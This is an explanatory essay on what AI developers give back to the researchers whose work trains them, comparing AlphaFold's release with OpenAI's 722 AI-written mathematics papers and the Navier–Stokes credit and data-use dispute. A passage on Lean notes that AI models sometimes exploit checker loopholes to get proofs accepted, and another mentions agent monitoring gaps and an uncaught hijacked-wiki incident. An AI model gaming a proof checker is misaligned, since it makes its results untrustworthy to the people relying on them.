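Developers may also want more than a fee. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that licensing, intellectual property agreements and prices based on outcomes would share in the value created as AI moves into areas such as drug discovery. If a company used a model to design a drug that earned $500 million a year, a 2% share would bring the model's developer $10 million annually, over 4,000 times the price of that subscription. The company might accept this in return for a lower fee, since it would owe little if the drug failed. This is less of a concern for the mathematician, because theorems can't be patented.

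Such deals would make it harder to argue that contributors have no claim on developers. If a developer deserves a share of the income from a drug because its model helped discover the drug, researchers could ask for a share of the income from the model because their papers helped train it. The developer could answer that its customers agreed to the price in advance, whereas the researchers published their papers without asking for one. That answer works best for papers whose authors chose CC BY.

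Users may also give up their data, and Guillen accuses the large AI companies of profiting from it. What mathematicians type into a chatbot can reveal more than what they publish. Before Pixton asks a model about a statement, he writes a careful, self-contained description of the problem, often when he is already deep into a line of thought. Most of this work is left out of arXiv papers and can only be inferred from them. Chat logs record it directly, which is why developers might want them. Some developers let users keep their chats out of training, but the Navier–Stokes dispute shows how much can depend on what happens to unpublished work.

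AI companies now also compete with mathematicians. Guillen says they are in effect telling users "we are going to compete with you", and that users must buy the product or fall behind. When OpenAI released its manuscripts in October 2026, some of its paying customers may have been working on the same problems. Their fees help fund a model that might prove a theorem before they do. Guillen fears that universities will either disappear or depend entirely on a few large corporations.

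Dependence is less of a danger while several companies sell similar chatbots, because a mathematician who dislikes one can switch to another. Free models such as Olmo 3 also limit what developers can charge for ordinary work. Neither competition nor free models help much if a problem can only be solved with a model that its developer won't sell.

### Who gets the strongest models

Cheap public chatbots can make science more equal. In their first study, Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that output rose by 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. The dating problem makes all these figures uncertain, but the experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It had a clear effect on revisions only among authors with fewer advantages, such as those outside English-speaking countries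 or early in their careers.

AI companies' internal models can also discourage researchers elsewhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when polynomial maps can be reversed. In *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, Hammersley, a co-founder of the writing tool Overleaf, cites this as an example of discovery moving into AI companies. He writes that only a few researchers, often the companies' own staff, have the best models and the software and computing power to make full use of them. He is excited by the pace of discovery and hopes it will create new work for everyone else, but he asks why other researchers should bother if the companies will always make the discoveries first.

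For researchers outside the companies, access can depend on whether a developer chooses to contact them. Guillen writes that OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October 2026 after sharing them with individual scientists, and that in one case it contacted only one person, whom it didn't name. He calls this patronage, though OpenAI describes it as working with academic communities. Under the non-disclosure agreements he describes, a professor who learned that a model had solved a problem might be unable to warn a student in the same department who was still working on it.

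There are good reasons to release a model in stages. A model that finds security flaws in software could also help criminals, so it makes sense to give it first to the people who fix those flaws. Hard problems can also take a lot of computing power, and a developer may not have enough to let everyone try them. Confidentiality gives experts time to check a proof before it is announced, and a false announcement could waste many people's time.

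These are reasons to limit access, but they don't explain why the company should choose who gets it. Observatories can't give every astronomer a night on a large telescope either, so astronomers apply for time and a committee ranks their proposals. A developer could set aside some computing time for mathematicians and let an outside committee award it, with stricter rules for dangerous uses. It could also publish the names of everyone who had early access, unless there is a security reason not to.

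In the example of the 100 researchers, the first user's advantage disappeared as soon as everyone else got the tool. If a developer gives its best model to only a few people, they can keep that advantage for as long as the developer restricts access. Other researchers may lose grants and credit to these users, even though their own papers helped train the model.

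## What comes back to the public: protein structures and mathematics

Developers sometimes give away what their models produce. In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and a database of its predictions. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers written by an AI model. Both companies had built on decades of public research, and neither charged for the results. Biologists mostly welcomed DeepMind's release, but many mathematicians were angry about OpenAI's. Comparing what the public supplied, what each developer added, what it released and what it kept helps explain why.

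### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Drug designers want to know the shape because it largely determines what the protein does, but finding it by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971, researchers have deposited experimentally determined structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that grew from seven structures to about 250,000 by 2026. Anyone may use them for any purpose, including commercial ones.

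RCSB, the American organisation that helps run the archive, estimates that determining a structure costs about $100,000 on average, so replacing the archive would cost about $25 billion. Replacement cost is a poor guide to value, as with Kandpal and Raffel's estimate of what training text would cost to write. But developers had no substitute for the archive, whereas they can usually replace one website with another.

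Academics also supplied the test, a contest called CASP that they have run since 1994. Experimenters provide the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures they have found but not yet published. Competitors predict the structures, and the organisers compare the predictions with the experiments. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where a score of about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment.

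DeepMind added the model's design and the computing power. AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence and searches public databases for similar sequences in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The model uses such clues to estimate how each pair of amino acids is arranged, then predicts where the atoms go, with a confidence score for each part. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the archive. It also used an early version to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins and added the higher-confidence predictions to the training data.

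In July 2021 DeepMind published the method behind AlphaFold 2 and the code for running it. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, it also opened a database that grew within a year from about 350,000 predicted structures to more than 200 million. Companies may use the predictions too, if they give credit. DeepMind withheld little besides its training code, and academics later wrote their own version, OpenFold.

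The database held about a thousand times as many structures as the archive did. Nobody was ever going to determine most of them by experiment, so the predictions displaced little experimental work. They also led to new research. In 2023 biologists sorted the whole database into about 2.3 million groups of similar shapes and found that nearly a third of the groups matched nothing previously described. Experimenters use the predictions to interpret their own X-ray data, and experiments are still needed because AlphaFold 2 is weak on proteins that change shape or have floppy parts.

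The groups that had spent years trying to predict structures themselves did lose their main problem. But they received the model that had outperformed theirs, and could run it on any protein and study it to build something better. David Baker's group at the University of Washington had a rival nearly as accurate by July 2021, after DeepMind outlined its approach at the contest. This suggests that universities might have solved the problem without DeepMind a few years later. Even so, getting 200 million structures for free, and a few years sooner, was a large return on the public's data.

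### AlphaFold 3 and its open competitors

DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3, which it announced in May 2024. The model also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind trained it on the same public archive but published the paper in *Nature* without the code. Researchers could use the model only through a website and only for non-commercial work. The website allowed a short list of small molecules and, at first, ten predictions a day. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest to the journal.

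Six months later DeepMind released the code, and it now gives the trained model to academics who apply for it. They may not use the model commercially or train a similar one on its predictions. The Protein Data Bank had set no such conditions for DeepMind.

DeepMind had a commercial reason for these limits. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses the technology to design drugs. In January 2024, Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that brought in $82.5 million upfront and could be worth nearly $3 billion if the drugs succeed. Isomorphic can fairly answer that getting from a protein's shape to a medicine takes much more work, which it and its partners pay for. But that doesn't justify barring a university spin-off from using a model trained on structures that universities supplied.

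Competitors soon released models without these limits. In November 2024 researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 and could be used freely by companies. Its successor, Boltz-2, also predicts how tightly a drug will bind. OpenFold, a group of academics and companies, released a preview of its own version in October 2025. These groups could catch up because the archive was still open and DeepMind's paper had described the method in detail.

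The second condition no longer holds. In February 2026 Isomorphic reported that its new Drug Design Engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how proteins bind drugs, but it did not explain how to build the engine. Universities still have the data, but they have to work out the method themselves. The public contributed much the same to AlphaFold 2 and the Drug Design Engine, but got far less back from the Drug Design Engine.

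### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company put 722 papers covering 372 problems online, and it withdrew three of the papers the next day. A sign error had ruined the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

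OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 on which it made progress were about 9% of the total. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of those 372 problems (about 234) and settled special cases of another 27%.

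The most admired paper concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. These zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on its centre line. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin sliver at the edges, which narrows towards nothing. The model proved that the outer eighth of the strip on each side contains no zeros. The number of primes below $x$ therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who said that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal", the highest prize in mathematics.

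This proof comes with code in Lean, so a computer has checked it. About 45% of the papers have such code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about Lean, but the three that OpenAI withdrew do not. A Lean check is useful evidence that a theorem is correct, but the post warns that code written by AI needs some tests first, and that nobody has yet done them systematically for OpenAI's release. Lean has had a bug in the part that checks proofs, and AI models sometimes exploit loopholes to get a result accepted. A reader also needs to see which theorem the code proves. In about 38 of 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon. One paper solves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had never presented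 it as covering more.

The public contributed more than the papers used in training. Mathematicians had also found the problems, worked out which ones mattered and published them, and volunteers had written the Lean library in which many of the statements are expressed. OpenAI added the model and the computing power. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, not counting the far greater cost of building the model.

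OpenAI kept the model private, at least on the day of the release, along with most of the record of how it was used. Leech and colleagues note that only ten proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

### What mathematicians had asked for

Before the release, mathematicians had told OpenAI what they wanted. On 11 September, a few days after the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration. Terence Tao, one of the 25, also posted it on his blog, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). He regretted that they had not consulted as widely as the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration, but thought the matter too urgent to wait.

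The medallists argue that mathematics exists to give people "conceptual understanding and insight" as well as solutions, and that AI companies endanger this by mass-producing proofs (Howlett, *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). They see their field as an early example of what may happen to other sciences and creative professions. More than 7,000 people had signed within a week.

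Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that the meaning of mathematical understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept proofs by computer and proofs thousands of pages long that no one person can fully absorb. He doesn't think it is necessarily a flaw if interpreting an AI's output takes a whole community of mathematicians.

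OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members accept no payment. One member, Hairer (2026), writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from keeping confidences.

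AGMAI surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies and published its advice on 29 September. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", and the rest is advice for companies that continue. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with the papers a week later, credits the group's advice, but the company followed only some of it.

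| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No tests of advanced problems on internal models | Tried about 4,000 problems on one |
| An archive that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub page and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published them for ten results |
| The number of failures, and how it chose the problems | Published the number of problems tried |
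| Lean proofs as far as possible | Included Lean code with about 45% of the papers |
| Thorough citations and readable papers | Promised to do better in future releases |
| Money for people to study the results, with existing non-profits deciding who gets it | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI ignored the first request because, it said, it wants to give scientists its best tools and can develop them faster if it tests its internal models on mathematics and other sciences. It also said it was working towards releasing the model.

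Mathematicians could also supply problems for such tests that they have solved but not yet published, as experimenters do with protein structures for CASP. Then no one would lose a problem they were working on to a model. But this would measure only whether a model can do what people have already done. A company that wants to know whether its model can go further has to try it on unsolved problems. It could still let mathematicians choose some of those problems, or ask who was working on them.

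### The Association for Human Mathematics

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which a group of mathematicians had launched in September, condemned the release the following day. In a statement, it called the release "a demonstration of power" and said, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The AHM rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

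This last objection is weak. Mathematicians publish open problems so that somebody will solve them, and have never required the solver to get permission. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares the complaint to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove his new identities. Ramanujan was a self-taught Indian mathematician who had sent Hardy pages of them. Aaronson does want mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, but he points out that the association speaks only for its members.

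The association's argument is stronger when it cites AGMAI, since OpenAI claimed the group's guidance while disregarding its main request. But AGMAI also advised companies that already have significant results to release them as soon as possible. OpenAI had the solutions by October, so publishing them followed that advice, even if AGMAI had not recommended producing them.

Guillen objects to the timing because OpenAI had given assurances in August that it wouldn't release its solutions all at once. A slower release would have given mathematicians more time to take in each result, but it would also have left people working for months on problems that OpenAI had already solved. A doctoral student in that position would surely rather know. Publishing everything quickly was probably the lesser harm, though publishing a list of the solved problems first, and the papers later in batches, might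 have been better than either.

### Whether a published solution repays mathematicians

Many mathematicians just want to know the answer. Miek Messerschmidt, who teaches at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, gave Claude a problem he had been unable to solve, and it found a solution within half an hour. *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026) reports that he was relieved not to have to go any further down a dead end, but also disconcerted.

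A solution can also be useful to people who never worked on the problem. Many papers prove results that hold if there are no zeta zeros in a certain region, and some of these results no longer depend on that assumption. Four other papers in the release cite the new theorem, and Leech and colleagues found an outside paper that builds on it. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a reaction from the mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognised a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two almost unrelated problems. He had helped to develop the method, and in return he learned that it works in places he might never have tried.

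Any number of people can use a theorem, but credit for proving it first is limited. If recognition is all scientists keep from their work, as Merton argued, whoever publishes a proof first takes that recognition away from everyone else who was close.

Suppose three mathematicians have each spent two years on a problem, and one of them would have solved it next year. If an AI company publishes a solution now, the public gets the theorem a year early and all three lose their chance at the credit. If nobody would have solved it for fifty years, the public gains much more, and probably fewer people lose. Whether a solution is a good return depends on how much sooner it arrives and who was already working on it. OpenAI could have asked mathematicians about this before choosing its problems, but Henry Wilton, another of the mathematicians who replied to Proofs and Prompts, complains that it has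 not explained how it chose them.

Mathematicians often beat one another to proofs, and the losers don't usually accuse the winner of wrongdoing. But a human winner can give talks and answer questions, and none has ever solved the main problems of several fields on the same day. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who studies probability, said that every major open problem he had publicly mentioned in his career was on OpenAI's list.

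Wilton sees the problems themselves as a resource that the community built over decades or centuries. "The value they have is the value we have given them," he writes, because they set long-term goals and let people measure progress. He considers it unjust that OpenAI's model learned to reason from work that mathematicians had made freely available, and that the company then used the model on these problems to advance its financial interests.

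His argument is stronger than the complaint that nobody asked OpenAI for help, but it goes too far if it means that solving a problem uses up something valuable. Problems give people a goal only because somebody might solve them. The loss is serious if mathematicians can't find new goals as fast as AI reaches the old ones, or if universities keep hiring people for solving problems that a machine can solve more cheaply.

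Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, gives a precedent for the first danger. In the 1980s mathematicians announced that they had classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Many then lost interest in the subject, although deep questions remained and the proof had gaps and needed rewriting. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, thinks the same could happen to the fields that OpenAI's papers affected most. He calls the papers' release a watershed, but describes them as "atrociously written" and poorly attributed. He sees a solved problem as a starting point for finding new ones, and wants mathematics departments to hire people who work that way, since departments have more control over hiring than over the behaviour of AI companies.

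Somebody also has to work through the papers. Aaronson expects mathematicians to find many new uses for the ideas, some practical, but only after understanding them. If one mathematician spent a month on each of the 722 papers, the work would take 60 years. OpenAI has promised to support some of this work, and AI tools may make it faster. Still, a mathematician who does it for free adds to the value of OpenAI's release, and may also have helped train the model.

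A published solution benefits the public and mathematicians who want to know the answer or can use the method. It does not compensate those who were trying to find the solution themselves, and it provides no funding for explaining it.

### Tao's change of mind

Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI earlier in 2026. By September, Howlett reports, he was calling the video "that infamous advertisement" and wrote that the situation had become much worse. He thought AI companies had become too focused on racing to build powerful autonomous systems, whether or not they benefited society.

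Tao (2026) posted the slides for his October public lecture at Caltech as *Math 2.0*. He had planned the lecture more than a year earlier as "Machine Assisted Proof", but recent events made him change much of it. He argues that proofs used to be scarce. Finding one usually took a lot of expertise, so journals, prizes and universities could treat solving problems as a sign of progress in understanding. Tao thinks proofs are now becoming abundant, and people with no special knowledge can increasingly get one by asking a model. The number of solved problems is no longer a measure of how much anyone understands, and he considers it harmful to keep pursuing solutions for their own sake.

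Tao also says AI companies chose mathematics because a computer can check a proof, nobody needs a laboratory to produce one, and an enormous amount of the literature is available digitally. If he is right, mathematicians' habit of sharing their work was one reason AI disrupted their field before most others.

Tao still wants mathematicians to use AI, and he uses one to maintain a summary of his views on the subject. In what he calls "Math 2.0", the tools would support the mathematical community and help people apply mathematics sensibly to the real world. He also thinks mathematics is far from finished, because most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even when companies use huge amounts of computing power on them, and there will always be harder ones.

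Tao's argument partly supports OpenAI's critics, because it shows that a thousand more solutions might do little for understanding. But a particular solution may still be valuable, and some of OpenAI's papers contain ideas that mathematicians are eager to learn.

### Tools and answers

The clearest difference between the two cases is that biologists could use AlphaFold 2 on their own questions. A researcher who studied an obscure parasite could look up its proteins or run the model on a new one. OpenAI gave mathematicians answers to questions it had chosen, many of which they were still working on, but did not give them the model, which could have answered others. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist in China, had tried many times to get ChatGPT to settle a famous question about an object called Thompson's group F before OpenAI's internal model settled it. He wrote, "I guess I didn't have the newest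 model or enough tokens."

Some mathematicians would have preferred access to the model over the papers. According to a summary by the mathematician Capucci (2026), AGMAI advises that companies would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician fair access to their best models. Mathematicians could then decide which problems to give to a machine. A colleague could still use the model to solve your problem first, but everyone would at least have the same tool. If OpenAI releases the model at a price that universities can afford, as it says it wants to, its return to mathematicians will be much more like the return from AlphaFold 2.

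The papers could also become more like the protein database if somebody turned the proofs into a well-organised library. Lean would make this possible, because a computer can search formal proofs and reuse parts of one in another. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think that a large, coordinated effort of this kind could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore. But they are alarmed by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, because they expect that doing so would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage. Separate proofs that each define the same concepts in their own way are much harder to build on than a shared library. The Protein Data Bank was so useful for training partly because curators had spent decades checking its entries and keeping them in a common format.

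## Unpublished drafts in commercial tools: the Navier–Stokes dispute

Four weeks before OpenAI released its 722 papers, it announced that the same internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Two mathematicians had spent most of the previous year on closely related problems and put their unpublished drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

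### The problem and the line of attack

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time.

The equations, for a fluid of constant density, are

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

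Here $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and $f$ any outside force. When $\nu = 0$, the Navier–Stokes equations become the Euler equations, which researchers often study alongside them. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements as a solution. Under statements A and B, the flow always stays smooth. Under C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, it can break down.

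The problem is still hard when a force is allowed. Anyone can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the first equation and calculate the force that would produce it, but that force will normally become infinite too. The difficulty is finding a flow in which the other terms grow without limit but cancel so exactly that only a smooth force is left.

Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach that led to the solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they stack an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, to produce a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. By 2023 the two mathematicians had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force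 was no longer smooth. Most of their colleagues were using computer simulations instead.

Tristan Buckmaster, one of the two mathematicians who used Codex, credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind his work and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 166-page proof also cites their research. *The Navier-Stokes Week* (eChai Ventures, 2026), a compilation of posts about the dispute, points out that OpenAI's social media announcement did not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it would have been nice to finish the job themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

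### A year of drafts and 88 hours of agents

Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, worked with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Buckmaster describes this as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer, and says he pays for his AI tools out of his research funds. The two used Codex and Anthropic's Claude. After months of slow progress, they found a proof on 15 August 2026 that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, and had checked it in Lean a week later.

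OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's side of the dispute. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. They decided to try their new model on all the open ones, using groups of AI agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Separate groups received the four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

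The researchers also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

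OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) calculates that the text the agents wrote for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 43% of that text, or $6.5 million, which few mathematicians could pay out of a research grant.

### The calls on 6 September

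Rumours were now spreading in both directions. Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to explain that his work with Alpöge was not an Anthropic project. Three days later Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, texted Alpöge that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input" and that the academic credit belonged to Alpöge and Buckmaster.

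Bubeck and a colleague spoke to Buckmaster twice that afternoon, without Alpöge. Buckmaster described the calls in a public statement, and Bubeck replied on X. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports his reply.

| | Buckmaster's account | Bubeck's account |
|---|---|---|
| Human input | The claim of "very little" was untrue. A whole team had worked on the problem and had tried several things. | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. |
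| Authorship | Bubeck said twice that he wanted Alpöge removed. | He never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He said it "would be simpler" if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic. |
| Alpöge's role | The collaboration was private. | The pair admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. |
| Buckmaster's career | When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. | Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. Bubeck asked why anyone would risk a career over them, then took the remark back. |

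Bubeck has apologised for what he called an "extremely poor choice of words" about Buckmaster's career. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Bubeck and everyone else had acted with integrity. No independent party has checked either account.

Bubeck and Buckmaster disagree less about the authorship discussion than it appears. Bubeck says the two sides were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that an Anthropic employee shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's work. Buckmaster also describes an offer to write up that proof alone. So they seem to agree that Bubeck wanted Alpöge kept off that paper, and there is no sign that Bubeck tried to remove Alpöge's name from the Euler result.

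A company can reasonably refuse to give a competitor's employee access to an unreleased model. Deciding authorship by employer is harder to justify, because by academic custom authorship depends on who did the work. Neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge had found OpenAI's proof. If rewriting it would have earned Buckmaster authorship, it would have earned Alpöge authorship too.

Buckmaster turned down the offers. Just before midnight on 7 September, he and Alpöge published their results, sooner than they had wanted. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". OpenAI published its proof the next day. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair had been first on the Euler equations with a force and said it did not intend to claim the Clay prize.

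### Whether anyone looked up the drafts

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access.

Bubeck's text message is some evidence for the denial, because in it he offered Buckmaster and Alpöge the credit for solving Navier–Stokes, which they had not done. Anyone who had read their drafts would have known that their main result was about the Euler equations, and Bubeck says he learned this only on the call.

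The denial still depends on OpenAI's own account. The company says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout. But Brown acknowledged that its monitors used to run only on released products, not during tests, and TNW reports that no monitor caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. Buckmaster has not claimed that anyone read his drafts.

### Whether the drafts helped to train the model

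Buckmaster says he asked on the call whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions and was told that the model did not look up user data. That reply leaves his question open, because a model can learn from a text during training without looking it up later.

In its announcement, OpenAI said it was unlikely that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, in a statement to the New York Times, the company ruled out any influence on the system, through training or otherwise, from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the statement.

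The quoted statement covers the period in which the pair found their Euler proof, but not Buckmaster's earlier prompts or anything Alpöge typed into OpenAI's products. By Buckmaster's account, the pair had spent most of the year working through the literature and improving preliminary results, so the older drafts could also have contained useful ideas. The two-month limit might simply reflect how long usage data takes to reach a model in training, but the statement doesn't explain it. There appears to have been no independent audit since.

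Buckmaster also pointed out that OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August, after he and Alpöge had found their result. He took this as an admission that the company had used training data from that period. That doesn't follow, because a developer can train a model in September on text it collected in spring.

The similarity between the proofs is hard to interpret. OpenAI says they differ significantly, but Bubeck told reporters that the Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Alpöge's first impression was that it looked more like another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had not released. Buckmaster was suspicious as soon as he heard the word "forced", because he knew of almost nobody else trying that route. But two teams could easily have started from the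 same papers, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, the official problem allows a force, and OpenAI says it assigned agents to every version.

Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether his data was used and that he is not accusing anyone. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks even the insinuation is unfair to OpenAI.

Another mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, had already raised the same question. On 1 August OpenAI announced that Astra had constructed the first known non-sofic group, a group that finite sets of permutations cannot approximate. Thom had spent months working on related ideas in ChatGPT. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he asked OpenAI whether his chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked. A researcher replied that this had not happened. Thom now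 thinks the reply was true only of direct access, and he calls it dishonest in hindsight.

Thom had switched off training on 29 June, but it was unclear whether his earlier chats had been used. He was also surprised that Astra had used the same approach as him, since most researchers favoured a different one. He does not claim to have proof, and has asked OpenAI to explain the basis for its denial.

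### Whether a rumour was enough

OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted the effort. Altman wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved one. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour and found that no OpenAI employee spreading it could name a source outside the company.

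Even a false rumour can make an expensive attempt look worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt would cost a company $5 million and success would bring publicity worth $50 million. If the company thinks it has a 2% chance of success, the expected return is $1 million, so it won't try. If it hears that a competitor's model has succeeded and raises its estimate to 20%, the expected return is $10 million.

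Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone to set AI agents to find it. He suspects that OpenAI saw a chance to show off its model and didn't think hard about how scooping its own users would look.

It matters whether the rumour included the method. A company that hears a problem has been solved learns that it may be worth attempting, and if it also hears which method worked, it learns where to look. OpenAI admits only to hearing that the problem had been solved. Bryan wrote that the company had followed a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work", though he gave no source in his post. OpenAI's records of its early prompts could show which account is right.

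Mathematicians also hear rumours about one another's work and sometimes race to finish first, but they can rarely put the equivalent of 10,000 assistants on a problem within a week, and they rarely sell their rivals research tools. No privacy setting would have prevented the race, because the rumour could have reached OpenAI even if the pair had never used Codex.

### What account settings protect

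Whether OpenAI may train on a draft depends mainly on the kind of account its author uses. Popular AI's summary of the company's terms and Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, agree on the defaults for personal and enterprise accounts.

| Account | May OpenAI train on what users enter? |
|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT or Codex | Yes, unless the user opts out |
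| Business products | No, by default |
| API, which lets a customer's own software send text to the model | No, by default |

Opting out applies only to new conversations. Under OpenAI's terms, if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, the company may still use the whole conversation for training. The consumer version of Claude is opt-out too.

OpenAI's training data includes users' interactions with ChatGPT, according to OIPC BC, the privacy regulator of British Columbia, though the vast majority comes from public websites.

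Under these terms, the protection depends on who bought the account, regardless of the work's value. The mathematician's drafts stay out of training by default in a business account that the university pays for, but they may be used for training if the mathematician buys a personal subscription with grant money and never opens the settings. A co-author who pastes the same draft into another account makes a separate choice, perhaps without knowing it. The products and settings that Buckmaster and Alpöge used are not public.

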